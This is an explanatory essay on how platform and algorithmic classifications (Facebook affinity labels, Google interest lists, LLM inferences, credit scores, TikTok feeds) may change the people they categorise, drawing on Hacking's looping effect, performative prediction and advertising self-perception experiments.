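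The label "multicultural affinity" was less accurate. Facebook had assigned it to 21 per cent of the sample, about 200 people, and linked nearly all of them to African American, Hispanic or Asian American culture. It had no such label for white culture. Of the people with the label, 60 per cent said they had a strong affinity with the group they were linked to, and 37 per cent said they did not. Fifty-seven per cent said they belonged to the group, and 39 per cent said they did not. An advertiser who used the label as a substitute for ethnicity would therefore have been wrong about four people in ten, though Facebook could reply that the label described activity and was never meant to identify anyone's ethnicity.

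Hitlin and Rainie add in a footnote that a political label may matter less to Facebook and advertisers than the group of users it identifies. A man who would never call himself a liberal may like and click on the same things as people who do, so an advertiser can still reach him through the label. Many users were uncomfortable that Facebook had made their list, including 78 per cent of those who found it inaccurate and 48 per cent of those who found it accurate.

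Facebook has since withdrawn both kinds of label from advertisers. It retired the multicultural affinity labels in August 2020, according to Bloomberg News' *Facebook limits ad targeting some marketers linked to race* (2020), but kept a similar option. Brookings' *Solving the problem of racially discriminatory advertising on Facebook* compares the African American affinity group, which had 87.2 million members in 2020, with the interest "African-American culture", which had 79.4 million in 2021.

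In January 2022 Meta began removing ad-targeting options that referred to political affiliation, race or ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation, as Chen (2021) had announced in *Updating Meta's Detailed Targeting options starting January 19, 2022*. Meta gave examples but no complete list, according to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024). The Markup's *Facebook Promised to Remove "Sensitive" Ads. Here's What It Left Behind* (2022) found that "Young conservatives" and "Hispanic culture" had gone, but that advertisers could still easily target the same people because obvious proxies for race, religion, health and sexual orientation remained.

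Meta may not need such labels to predict behaviour. MediaPost's *Meta Further Consolidates Ad-Targeting Options* says Meta reported a 22.6 per cent lower median cost per conversion, such as a purchase, in campaigns without detailed targeting exclusions. Meta has an interest in persuading advertisers to let its model choose who sees their ads, so an independent test would be more convincing.

### Judging Google's interests and a language model's inferences

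For *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?*, Farke and Golla (2023) had 170 Americans install a browser extension in May 2022 that picked out up to nine of their past searches, YouTube videos and Maps entries. Participants wrote down the interests they thought Google would infer from each. The 133 who had not switched off personalised advertising then saw the interests Google had actually listed for them, a median of 180 each. Google did not show which activity had led to which interest, so participants had to guess at the connections.

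About a quarter of the participants' labels also appeared on Google's list (700 of 2,615). People often wrote something specific, like "Minecraft", where Google used a broader heading, so the share that didn't match is not an error rate. When participants judged the list, 65 called it moderately or extremely accurate, 50 somewhat accurate, 15 slightly accurate and 3 not at all accurate. Even so, 54 people described mistakes. One had never looked at anime or bread makers. Another complained that Google could not tell a lasting interest from a single search, or from a search for somebody else.

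Participants became less concerned about Google's data collection after seeing the list, mainly because they found the interests generic, harmless or wrong. Broad labels are easier to get right, as the brokers' sports segment showed, so people may rate such a list as accurate even if Google doesn't know them well. The sample probably also over-represents people who worry less about privacy, since participants had to give researchers access to their Google activity.

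Platforms also look more accurate when people rate the whole list than when they rate each entry. Farke and Golla cite research by Bashir and colleagues, who went through people's profiles from Google, Facebook and two other companies with them and found that participants were strongly interested in only 27 per cent of the entries. At that rate, someone with 180 listed interests would be strongly interested in about 49 of them, and might still call the list somewhat accurate.

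Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, did ask about single entries. They built a tool that uses a language model to infer things people never stated from their exported ChatGPT conversations. In one invented example from the paper, a woman asks for help with a sick-leave note, and the inference is that she may feel under pressure at work. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users each judged about twelve such inferences, 215 in all. They rated 77.2 per cent as accurate and 7.0 per cent as neutral, which leaves about 16 per cent inaccurate. Some mistakes resembled the ones people found in Google's lists. One participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool treated a detail in it as a fact about that participant. It also treated another participant's single request as a habit.

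The 77.2 per cent figure doesn't measure how often a chatbot company's own profiles are right, because the researchers' tool made the inferences and participants didn't judge a random sample of them. Participants chose half because they stood out, and the tool chose the rest because they were sensitive. An inference that someone "may" feel something is also hard to call wrong.

Of the 166 accurate inferences, participants thought 23 were not useful for the system to have, and 15 made them uncomfortable, including one about legal records and gender identity. Another 22 inferences were inaccurate and also made participants uncomfortable. Monteiro and colleagues also asked who should be able to use the inferences. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants' average comfort was 3.75 with the chatbot company using them to improve conversations and 2.58 with advertisers using them to target advertisements.

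## How can a category change the people in it?

Suppose Ines finds out that the video app has labelled her as interested in bicycle repair. She might decide that the label suits her and sign up for an evening class, or she might take offence and skip every bicycle video from then on. In both cases she changes because she has learned of the label. If she never learns of it, the label can still change her through what the app shows her. She might watch a few of the extra bicycle videos because they are there, and six months later have bought a tool for repairing chains.

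Categories can change people through awareness or treatment. Awareness changes people who know or guess their label and respond to it, but most of the Facebook users in Pew's survey had not known that the company kept such labels. Treatment happens when an institution's staff or software uses a label to decide what to show or offer people, who need not know the label exists. An example is ad delivery, in which the platform chooses who sees an advertisement within the audience the advertiser selected.

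### Learning of the label

In *Making Up People* (London Review of Books, 2006), Ian Hacking calls the people researchers classify "moving targets" because they react to being described, and after a while the description no longer fits them. He calls this the looping effect. A classification can also create a kind of person who, in a certain sense, did not exist before, which Hacking calls "making up people".

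Hacking's main example is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few American psychiatrists began to diagnose it, and their first patients had two or three personalities each. Within a decade the average was 17. Having many personalities became a standard symptom, and therapists began to draw out more of them as part of the treatment. Psychiatrists also attributed the condition to sexual abuse in early childhood that the patient had repressed, and patients then recovered memories of such abuse. In 1986 Hacking wrote that there could never be "split bars" for people with multiple personalities in the way that there were gay bars, but in 1991 he went to one.

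Hacking's argument rests on the claim that multiple personality was not a way to be a person in 1955 but had become one by 1985, meaning a way to experience oneself and to deal with family and employers. He thinks both believers in the diagnosis and sceptics could accept this. He separates it from the claim that there were no multiple personalities in 1955 and many in 1985, which both camps reject. Believers think such people existed earlier and went undiagnosed, and sceptics think there were never any. Hacking applies the first claim to high-functioning autism too, although he is sure that people with those traits existed long before the term did. An accurate label can therefore still change people by giving them a new way to understand themselves. Experiments on self-perception look for an effect of this kind from advertisements.

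Hacking describes five parts of this process: the classification, the people in it, the institutions around it, the knowledge that circulates about such people, and the experts who produce that knowledge. Multiple personality had clinics, a society with annual meetings, weekend courses for therapists, and talk shows that spread the theory about childhood abuse. Most advertising categories have far fewer institutions and experts around them. The video app can put Ines under "bicycle repair", but no expert goes on television to explain what such people are like or what made them that way. If institutions caused much of the change in Hacking's cases, a label on a settings page should affect people less than a diagnosis does.

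Hacking (1999), in *The Social Construction of What*, discusses a category closer to those of platforms, the "child viewer" of television. Children had watched television since it existed, but they became a distinct kind of person only when adults began to treat their viewing as a social problem. Researchers studied them, and an inventor built the V-chip so that parents could control what they watched. Some parents began to treat their children as child viewers. The children knew what adults were saying about them and could adapt to it or rebel against it, and researchers might then have to revise their findings. Hacking uses the example to show how the interaction would work, and does not measure how many children came to see themselves this way.

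People can also get so used to a classification that they stop noticing it. In *Sorting Things Out* (2000), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied classifications that had become part of forms, records and office routines, including the international list of diseases and the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. Under apartheid, an official's decision about someone's race determined where that person could live and whom they could marry. People had to arrange their lives around the category whether or not they accepted it. Drawing on Bowker and Star, Gillespie argues that a database category is a claim about how things are and how they should be, and that software then applies this claim automatically. For example, once Amazon's records marked a book as "adult", the software excluded its sales from the count without anyone having to decide again.

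### Treatment without awareness

Apartheid's categories would have changed people's lives even if nobody had believed in them, because officials acted on them. In the London Review of Books essay, Hacking mentions a rival view that people are changed by how they are treated rather than by ideas. Writers on algorithmic categories are often closer to that view than to Hacking's.

*A New Algorithmic Identity* (Cheney-Lippold, 2011) described how marketing companies infer categories of identity from people's web browsing. Cheney-Lippold later called such categories "measurable types" in *We Are Data* (2017). The measurable type "woman" means whatever pattern in the data a system uses to pick out women, whether or not it matches anyone's body, upbringing or account of herself.

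Suppose an advertising company labels users "woman" if their browsing resembles that of users who said they were women. If Ines reads only about bicycle chains for a month, her score may drop below the threshold, and the company will start showing her advertisements meant for men. The definition can also change while her behaviour stays the same. If many users labelled "woman" start watching football, and the engineers retrain the model on its own labels, watching football becomes evidence of being a woman. It's Her Factory's *Feminist Theory Week 8* quotes Cheney-Lippold making this point about a gender algorithm, which "can name X as male" but can also develop what "male" comes to mean.

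A measurable type can have serious consequences for someone who never learns of it. Institute of Network Cultures' *Dividual Privacy in the Era of Algorithmic Profiling* (2020) recounts Cheney-Lippold's example of the category "terrorist", which the US National Security Agency bases partly on an algorithm's analysis of metadata, such as records of who contacted whom. His first chapter quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency: "We kill people based on metadata." Someone whose records fit the pattern has no chance to adopt the label or dispute it.

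Consumer credit is a more ordinary and better documented case. In *Classification Situations*, Fourcade and Healy (2017) start from the sociologist Max Weber's idea that people belong to the same class when they have similar life chances in a market. They argue that scores now help create these market positions. They use the term "classification situation" for a market position that a scoring or sorting system assigns to a person and that affects the person's life chances. FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, claims that lenders use its scores in 90 per cent of US lending decisions.

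Fourcade and Healy distinguish classifications that keep people out of a market from those that sort people within it. American banks used to refuse many poor customers. Scoring allowed lenders to accept them at a higher price, and between 1996 and 2007 the number of shops offering payday loans, small advances on a person's wages, rose from 2,000 to 23,600. The loans typically cost more than 400 per cent a year. Someone who gets bad terms because of a risky record is more likely to stay risky, since the terms make the debt harder to repay. Fourcade and Healy cite economists who found that such borrowing traps people in cycles of debt and leads to more bankruptcies. A low score can therefore prove correct partly because lenders acted on it.

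Credit scores also change people's behaviour because people know they are being scored, though mostly among those who are better off. In a 2009 survey, 56 per cent of Americans with incomes above $75,000 had obtained their credit report, compared with 18 per cent of those with incomes below $25,000. An industry of advisers teaches people how to raise their scores. People near the bottom do less to raise theirs, and Fourcade and Healy think many see their score as a lost cause.

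The evidence on credit scores does not isolate the effect of the score, because people with low scores also tend to have less money, and lenders have a long history of excluding Black Americans. It does show a plausible mechanism that works whatever borrowers think of the label. A credit score also affects people's lives far more than a label such as "interested in bicycle repair", so credit is probably close to the upper limit of what treatment by a commercial category can do to someone.

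### Performative prediction

In *Performative Prediction*, the computer scientists Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their simplified version of the credit example, a bank predicts that an applicant may default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Economists had worried about such predictions for much longer. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, begin with Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so turn out wrong. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a forecaster could still be right, because if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will come true even after it is published.

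Machine learning has mostly assumed that the data stay the same whatever the model predicts. Perdomo and colleagues drop this assumption. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that people produce once the model is in use. The loss ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly the model predicts a record z. Retraining then follows the rule

$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_k)}\left[\ell(\theta; z)\right]$$

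In the process the formula describes, engineers collect the records that people produced under the current model, choose the model with the smallest expected loss on those records, and put it into use. The data then shift again, but the formula does not include the reason. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the framework also covers people who change their data to get a different result. It can therefore describe changes that result from people's awareness of being classified, as well as changes that result from how they are treated.

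A model with a single number shows what the rule does. Let θ be the share of Ines's clicks that an app predicts will go to political posts. The higher the prediction, the more political posts the app puts at the top of her feed. Suppose the actual share is

$$0.2 + 0.5\,\theta$$

so that a fifth of her clicks would go to politics even if the app predicted none. If the loss is the squared error, the best single prediction for a batch of clicks is their average. Each retraining therefore sets the new prediction to the share the app has just observed.

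| Round | Prediction | Share of clicks that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.3625 |
| 4 | 0.3625 | 0.38125 |

The prediction's distance from 0.4 halves in every round, and at 0.4 the predictions stop changing, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. If the app starts too high, at 0.9, its predictions fall to 0.65, 0.525 and 0.4625 and also approach 0.4. At 0.4, the model predicts the share of Ines's clicks that go to politics exactly. But with a prediction of zero, only 20 per cent of her clicks would go to politics, so half of her political clicking results from the app's own predictions.

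An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this. Omar might give 40 per cent of his clicks to politics whatever the app showed him, and his record would look the same as Ines's. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point like 0.4 to an echo chamber, because the data that result from using the model are always consistent with it. To tell the two apart, the app would have to treat both for a while as if it had predicted 0.1. Ines's share would then fall to 0.25, while Omar's would stay at 0.4.

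Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also distinguish learning, which fits predictions to existing behaviour, from steering, which moves people towards behaviour that suits the platform. At the stable point, the average squared error for Ines is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the app predicted 0 and ranked her feed accordingly, only 20 per cent of her clicks would go to politics. The prediction would be too low, but the average squared error would fall to 0.20, because rarer clicks vary less and so make Ines easier to predict. A company that earns money from political clicks would presumably rather steer her towards more of them. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025), which studies yes-or-no outcomes like these clicks, notes that researchers have made significant progress in optimising predictions for accuracy after the shift they cause, but know much less about the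 broader impact of doing so.

Some predictions make themselves less likely to come true. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives the example of a heart disease prediction that influences a patient's treatment and habits. If it leads to better care, the disease becomes less likely. Strong reactions of this kind can keep retraining from settling on a stable prediction. If Ines disliked political posts so much that her share were 1 − θ, the predictions would alternate between 0.1 and 0.9 indefinitely, even though a prediction of 0.5 would come true.

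Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles at a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). The neural networks that rank feeds generally do not meet the convexity condition, so the theorem does not guarantee that a real platform's predictions would settle as they do for Ines.

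### Can a category without a name change anyone?

The patients Hacking wrote about could name their category, but Ines cannot say that she is at (0.8, 0.6) in an embedding, and those numbers may change when the model is next retrained. It is hard to see how anyone could identify with such a category or organise against it. If looping depends on people recognising themselves in a category, the clusters that platforms increasingly use should not cause looping.

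Treatment avoids part of this problem because it doesn't require the category to have a name. In the worked example, θ was only a number that changed the order of a feed. An app can also order a feed using a person's position in an embedding, and Ines will click on more of whatever it shows her without knowing that she belongs to a cluster.

In Hacking's own account, a classification can also change people who are unaware of it. In *The Social Construction of What*, he writes that women refugees who speak no English may, as a group, acquire the characteristics of women refugees because of how others classify them. *Cyborgs*, a page by the Brussels arts organisation Constant, quotes him making a similar point about hyperactive children, who need not know the classification for it to affect them, because the interaction takes place in "the larger matrix of institutions and practices". Drabek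 (2009), in *Interactive Classification and Practice in the Social Sciences*, argues that Hacking's account needs to include further forms of interaction.

These examples are a limited guide to embeddings, because in each of them somebody knew the category's name. Social workers knew who counted as a woman refugee, and teachers knew which children were hyperactive, but with an embedding there may be no name to know. In *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2007) describes how names and treatment can work together over time. He imagines captains of the Persian Empire sorting its subjects for administrative convenience. Some of these peoples would not have existed as a kind until the empire had classified, organised and taxed them. Over time they came to identify themselves by the categories, which they could do only because the tax collector had a name for them.

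Users may also supply words of their own. In *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, Longo and Kudina (2026) discuss scholars who think that algorithmic knowledge bypasses people's understanding of themselves and replaces it with statistical clusters. Longo and Kudina reply that people do not simply accept what a system produces. When users ask ChatGPT to describe them, they interpret the description, dispute it, edit it and share it with others. This reply is convincing for profiles written in words, like the ones Google's engineers generated from clusters of videos, but less so for an embedding that never leaves the company's servers.

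An unnamed cluster can therefore change what people do, but it probably cannot make up a kind of person in Hacking's sense until someone describes it. People who do not know they share a category cannot open a bar for its members or campaign to redefine it, as gay people did with the medical category of homosexuality. Constant change weakens the effect of treatment too, but only if the treatment changes along with the numbers. Retraining may give Ines a new position every day, but her feed will stay much the same if she remains near similar users and videos. If she got an entirely different feed every week, one week's treatment would probably add little to the next.

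### How strong is the feedback?

The 0.5 in the worked example is an invented figure, and a large one. Ines may simply like what she likes, in which case the app's predictions will hardly affect her. If b stands for the strength of the feedback, her share of political clicks is 0.2 + bθ, and the predictions settle at

$$\theta^* = \frac{0.2}{1-b}$$

The proportion of her political clicking that results from the predictions is then exactly b. At b = 0.5 the predictions settle at 0.4. At b = 0.05 they settle at about 0.21, so the app has added about one percentage point to the rate at which she would have clicked anyway. The theory gives no reason to expect one value rather than the other, so someone who believes in stable preferences can accept all of the mathematics and put b close to zero.

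Some kinds of feedback can affect people even when their preferences are stable. A borrower may be just as willing to repay a loan at 400 per cent interest as at 10 per cent, but less able to. The category then changes what the borrower can afford without changing what they want. Stable preferences are a better objection to claims about feeds, where the supposed effect is on people's interests.

Even a large b would not show that Ines had become more interested in politics. In the basic theory, the data depend only on the model now in use, so the same model always leads to the same behaviour. If the app went back to predicting zero, her share would immediately return to 0.2. She clicked on more political posts because more of them were at the top of her feed. To show that her interests had changed, a researcher would have to remove the treatment and find that she still clicked on more politics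 than she did before it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention many proposed extensions to the basic theory, but even an extension that allowed for lasting change would not be evidence that such change happens.

Gillespie describes "a recursive loop" between an algorithm's calculations and its users' activities, and suggests that Flickr's search algorithm may lead photographers to choose subjects it seems to favour. He warns, however, that it is easy to theorise about how users shift their worldviews to fit the algorithms' logic, but "substantially more difficult to document" it.

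The behaviour he could point to was more practical. Teenagers added unrelated brand names to their Facebook updates, hoping more friends would see them, and people sharing pirated music misspelled artists' names ("Britny Speers") so that record companies' software would miss the files. These people showed a kind of awareness, because they had a theory of how the software worked and changed what they typed to act on it. They had not necessarily changed their minds about brands or music. A Flickr photographer who takes more pictures of sunsets may have come to prefer sunsets or may only want more people to see the pictures, and we could not tell which from the uploads alone.

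## Does being classified change how people see themselves?

To find out whether a label has changed how people see themselves, researchers have to ask them. A few have run experiments in which they told participants that software had chosen an advertisement or a career for them, then measured how the participants described themselves. Others have interviewed people about their feeds, mostly on TikTok. Only the experiments can isolate a cause, because the interviews have no comparison group. But the experiments cover very little time, while the interviews cover years of people's lives.

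### Advertisements that people take personally

The main experiments are in *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016). Psychologists had long known that labels can affect behaviour. In one classic study, which the three researchers describe in The Conversation, people who had just given money to charity were more likely to give again if someone called them charitable. People who believe that a company chose to show them an advertisement for a green product after studying their browsing may infer that the company considers them green, even though the advertisement doesn't contain that label. Summers and colleagues call this an implied social label.

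In the first of four studies, researchers had 188 students spend ten minutes online and then showed them all the same advertisement for an invented restaurant serving "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". They told some students that the advertisement was based on their browsing, told others that it was based on details such as their age and gender, and gave the rest no reason. They then offered a discount coupon and asked how likely the students were to buy it, on a scale of 1 to 7. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Can Behavioural Targeting Affect How We Think About Ourselves?* reports an average of 4.18 in the browsing group, 3.39 in the demographic group and 3.56 in the group given no reason. Students in the browsing group were also more likely to say that the advertisement suggested they had sophisticated tastes in food, according to Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads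 can actually change how you view yourself* (2016).

The demographic group suggests that people were not just responding to personal attention. Any other woman of twenty might get the same demographically targeted advertisement, so a student learns little about herself from it. She may even resent it. Shaddy, Friedman and Toubia (2025) ran a Facebook campaign that showed more than 135,000 women an advertisement for a hard seltzer. According to UCLA Anderson Review, fewer clicked when the text began by telling them they were women. The research measured clicks and judgements of fairness, not self-image.

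The second study by Summers and colleagues measured self-image directly. After seeing an advertisement for an expensive watch, 197 people rated how sophisticated they were. Those who believed that the advertisement targeted them individually averaged 5.15, and those who didn't averaged 4.36. A third group, whom the researchers had prompted to think about sophistication before seeing the advertisement, averaged 4.54.

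The third group helps address an objection from the psychologist Paul Marsden. In *Transparent Behavioural Targeting Boosts Ad Effectiveness by 17%*, he suggests that the results may come from priming, in which reminding people of their past behaviour brings similar behaviour to mind and makes it more likely. In the watch study, priming people with the idea of sophistication seems to have made little difference. But the researchers primed an idea rather than a memory of the participant's own browsing, so they did not quite test Marsden's explanation.

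The third study used advertisements for a speaker, some of which presented it as environmentally friendly. People who saw the green version and believed it was aimed at them scored 4.71 for how green their habits were, against 4.44 for people who saw it without that belief. They were also keener to give money to an unrelated environmental charity. The university's press release says they were more likely to donate, but the researchers write of interest in donating, and Morgan, in *Behind the label*, mentions the amount people wanted to give. The study therefore probably measured intentions rather than payments, and people can express an intention more easily than they can act on it.

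In the last study, the researchers asked 269 adults how interested they were in outdoor activities, then showed them an advertisement for hot chocolate with either an outdoor or an indoor theme. People who already liked the outdoors and believed that the outdoor version targeted them rated themselves the most outdoorsy, at 6.32. Advertisements for outdoor products had no effect on people with no interest in the outdoors. Summers and colleagues conclude that the targeting must be "at least moderately accurate" for the label to change how people see themselves.

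The largest difference that Mobile Marketing Magazine reports from these studies was among people with little interest in the outdoors who saw the advertisement that suited them, apparently the indoor one. They rated themselves at 3.71 if they thought the advertisement was untargeted and at 2.23 if they thought it reflected their behaviour. The label seems to have strengthened a leaning they already had. Someone who hikes twice a year may come away from a targeted hiking advertisement feeling like a hiker, while someone who never hikes will think the company has made a mistake.

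The researchers had not matched the advertisements to anyone's browsing, so any effect they found came from what participants believed. For this reason, they expect a label's perceived accuracy to matter more than its actual accuracy. A platform with poor data could therefore still affect how its users see themselves, as long as its mistakes were believable.

Outside the laboratory, nobody tells people why they are seeing an advertisement. Advertisers can add the AdChoices icon, a small blue triangle, but surveys at the time suggested that few people knew what it meant. Summers and colleagues thought the effects might be stronger in real life, where advertisements actually match people's behaviour, but they expected little effect on anyone who didn't notice the targeting. In 2018 most Facebook users did not know that the company kept a list of their interests, so many people probably didn't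 notice it. TikTok's users, by contrast, generally assume that the app has chosen their videos for them.

Participants rated themselves soon after seeing the advertisements, so the studies can't show whether the changes lasted until the next day. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication in the ten years since. The four studies support one another to some extent, but they come from one team using one kind of deception, and some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

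If the effect is real, people may name an unnamed category themselves. Ines might see an advertisement for a mountain jacket because of her position in an embedding and conclude that the company thinks she is outdoorsy. A looping effect would probably require others in the same cluster to come up with a similar word.

### Career recommendations and an insulting gym advertisement

In a 2018 experiment by Megan French, women received career recommendations based on their entire Facebook history. *Adding Insult to Algorithm* (Petro, 2020) reports that these recommendations influenced how the women saw themselves. The change was greatest among women who thought the recommendation reflected their own interests and values, and smaller among those who attributed it to advertisers, other users or chance.

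French and Summers both used labels that most people would be content to have. Petro wanted to know what effect unwelcome labels have, since people search for things they would not tell a friend and then get advertisements for wrinkle cream and weight-loss programmes. She asked students for their Instagram data, told them a new system would use it to pick advertisements, and deleted the data as soon as it arrived.

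The 120 students who completed the experiment fell into five groups. Four groups saw three advertisements, the last of which was for ClassPass, an app for booking fitness classes. Its caption was either a friendly message about keeping up a workout during quarantine or a message that being at home was "no excuse to be lazy" and that readers should put the chips down. Petro told half of these students that the system had matched the advertisements to their data, and the other half that it had failed to read their data and picked at random. The fifth group saw no advertisements. Everyone then rated their own appearance from 1 to 4, and the averages were as follows.

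| | Told it was personalised | Told it was random |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly caption | 2.37 | 2.30 |
| Insulting caption | 2.01 | 2.62 |
| No advertisement | 2.35 (one group) | |

Students who thought the system had picked the insulting caption for them rated their appearance 0.61 points lower than those who thought it was random, a statistically significant difference. The friendly caption made no difference.

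Petro is cautious about the result because the deception did not work properly for the insulting caption. She asked the students to rate how personalised the advertisement seemed, from 1 to 7. Those told it was personalised gave an average rating of 3.74, slightly below the 4.08 from those told it was random. If the effect depends on believing that an advertisement is about oneself, it is odd that it appeared where that belief had not increased.

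Neither group differed significantly from the students who saw no advertisement. The difference of 0.61 combines a fall of 0.34 in one group and a rise of 0.27 in the other. The insult may have hurt the students who took it personally, the others may have felt better on learning that it was random, or the groups may have differed by chance. With about 24 students in each group, a simple calculation from Petro's figures puts the true difference anywhere between roughly 0.2 and 1 point, so the experiment was too small to show which explanation is right.

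Petro found little support for her other hypotheses. She had expected personalised advertisements to work by making people feel that they had an audience, but found no sign of this. The students' self-esteem didn't change the effect. Their explanations for why they had seen the advertisement didn't change it either, although they had in French's study. The insulting caption did not make the students more worried about privacy. The groups were small, so these null results are also weak evidence, and the students who remained may have been unusually relaxed about their data. Of the 298 who started the study, only 145 sent in their Instagram files, and several of the others told Petro they had second thoughts about sharing theirs.

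### Finding reasons for a wrong label

People sometimes try to explain a label that seems wrong rather than reject it. Motahhare Eslami and colleagues (2018) showed people the interests that an advertising system had inferred about them. Many participants who saw incorrect interests "tried to find reasons to justify those mistakes" (quoted in Petro). Hautea and colleagues (2020) similarly found that people who looked at how Google and Facebook had categorised them often believed a surprising entry must reflect something they had done online, even when they could not remember doing it.

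The Conversation's *Teens see social media algorithms as accurate reflections of themselves, study finds* describes interviews with teenagers who thought that apps like TikTok portrayed them quite accurately. They attributed anything that didn't fit to a glitch or a forgotten click. One teenager, who was recommended an unfamiliar show, supposed, "I interacted with it without actually realizing".

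These explanations let people keep a good opinion of the software, but most don't change how people see themselves. Someone who thinks "I must have clicked on that by accident" still doesn't believe that the label fits. Their self-image begins to change only if they think "perhaps I am more like that than I realised". Petro cites Eslami and colleagues for cases in which people did trust the algorithm over their own view of themselves, but the more common finding, that people make excuses for errors, is not evidence that they do so.

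How people react to a wrong classification also depends on whether it flatters them. Participants in Eslami's study were satisfied with an interest wrongly attributed to them if they would have been proud to have it, and dissatisfied if it was unflattering. Morgan mentions that users of the messaging app WeChat in China complained of humiliation because they had not received an advertisement for BMW. They took the omission as a judgement on them, although there is no sign that they accepted it.

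For *The Algorithmic Crystal*, Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 students in California who used TikTok. Most believed that the app learned who they were from their behaviour, and one called its accuracy "insane". The students recognised parts of themselves in the feed and valued it for covering many of their interests at once. They judged the feed against their self-image and wanted to correct it when the two didn't match, which is roughly the opposite of what happened in the advertising experiments. But all of them were active users, and someone who had found the feed wildly wrong might well have left TikTok before the interviews.

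### Sexuality and "the algorithm knew"

The strongest claims about self-image concern sexuality. In a 2026 Australian study, researchers coined the term "algorithmic outing" for cases in which a platform infers that a user is LGBTQ+ and reveals it through recommendations. They interviewed 20 LGBTQ+ adults aged 18 to 60. Several said the algorithm "knew" they were queer before they did, according to the University of Newcastle's *‘Outed’ by the algorithm*. The platform's evidence included likes, follows and time spent on particular videos.

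The term covers two events. In one, a person alone with a phone sees video after video about bisexuality and starts to wonder about their own orientation. In the other, the same videos appear where somebody else can see the screen, such as on a bus or at work. Only the first involves a change in self-image, and the second can harm people who have known their orientation for decades. Some participants found the experience validating, while others found it frightening, particularly in public or semi-public places. They responded by changing privacy settings, keeping several accounts or browsing passively.

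In 2020, Ellen Simpson, Bryan Semaan and Andrew Hamann interviewed 16 LGBTQ people and found that TikTok could validate and invalidate a person at the same time. University of Colorado Boulder's *CMCI researchers dive into ‘dual experience’ of LGBTQ users on TikTok* gives the example of a Black student who reached "gay TikTok" and found that it was basically white. Another participant, a woman who had struggled with her bisexual identity, found validation on TikTok. An Indigenous woman enjoyed videos by people from tribal communities, but following them also brought her videos of people appropriating her culture. Participants felt they had to stay vigilant because one stray click might change the whole feed. These people already had an identity and complained that the feed matched only part of it.

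TikTok's staff could also see a category that was hidden from the users in it. The Advocate's *TikTok Tracked When Users Watched Gay Content* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report on an internal dashboard where employees could look up the ID numbers of users who had watched videos grouped under topics such as "LGBT". TikTok did not ask users about their sexual orientation. Several employees objected to the dashboard in 2020 and 2021, fearing that a colleague might steal the data or blackmail someone. TikTok restricted access in 2021 and later deleted the feature.

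The dashboard listed people who had watched certain videos, although The Advocate writes that TikTok categorised them as gay. Many of them may have watched out of curiosity or because they had a gay brother. The danger came from how others might interpret the list. It could hardly have changed how people saw themselves if they did not know about it, although recommendations based on the same viewing might have.

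Heggestad, in *Coming Out through Algorithms*, objects to the idea that the algorithm "knew". The essay discusses a song by Sarah Barrios, who joked on TikTok that the app had made her gay, though she also sings in it that she had always known she wasn't straight. Heggestad also quotes a writer in *The Cut* who claims that TikTok "knows you better than you know yourself", one sentence after explaining that the app learns from what people watch. The writer's own choices had shaped her feed, but she credited the software with its contents.

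In Heggestad's view, such accounts leave out most of the people involved: those who made the videos, the gay and bisexual people who worked out over generations what those words could mean, and the viewer who decided that one of the words applied to her. Heggestad draws on Foucault, who described how people whom doctors had classified as homosexual adopted the medical vocabulary to demand recognition. A viewer in 2021 could therefore recognise herself in a category with a long history and a large community.

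Heggestad also discusses an online quiz called "Am I Gay?", which nearly ten million people have taken. One answer to its first question is "I think so. That's why I'm taking this quiz". Presumably many people who linger on coming-out videos are asking themselves the same thing. Another question is whether queer creators appear in the person's feed, so someone could watch a few videos out of curiosity, be shown more, and then count the extra videos as evidence that they are gay.

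The objection is convincing about credit. It does not show that the recommendations made no difference, and Heggestad does not claim that. A woman who would have come to the same conclusion at 40 may have reached it at 25 because TikTok showed her people she could identify with. Interviews can't settle this because nobody can observe what she would have thought without the app.

### What an audit of mental health videos can show

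Researchers can at least measure how quickly a feed reacts to behaviour. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) created 30 new TikTok accounts and had software operate them for a week in January 2026. On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and the other half searched for help or advice. After that, each account followed one of three rules as it scrolled through 40 videos a day. Some watched videos about mental health for an extra 25 seconds, some skipped them and watched other videos for longer, and some watched every video for about the same time.

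The researchers collected 8,727 recommended videos. Mental health videos made up about 45 per cent of the daily feed for accounts that lingered on them, about 11 to 13 per cent for accounts that avoided them and 16 to 20 per cent for accounts that treated all videos alike. What the accounts had searched for made little difference to these totals but did affect the mix. Among accounts that lingered, those that had searched for help got more supportive than potentially harmful videos, while those that had expressed distress got more potentially harmful than supportive ones. Accounts that had searched for help still received some potentially harmful videos, including some about suicide and self-harm.

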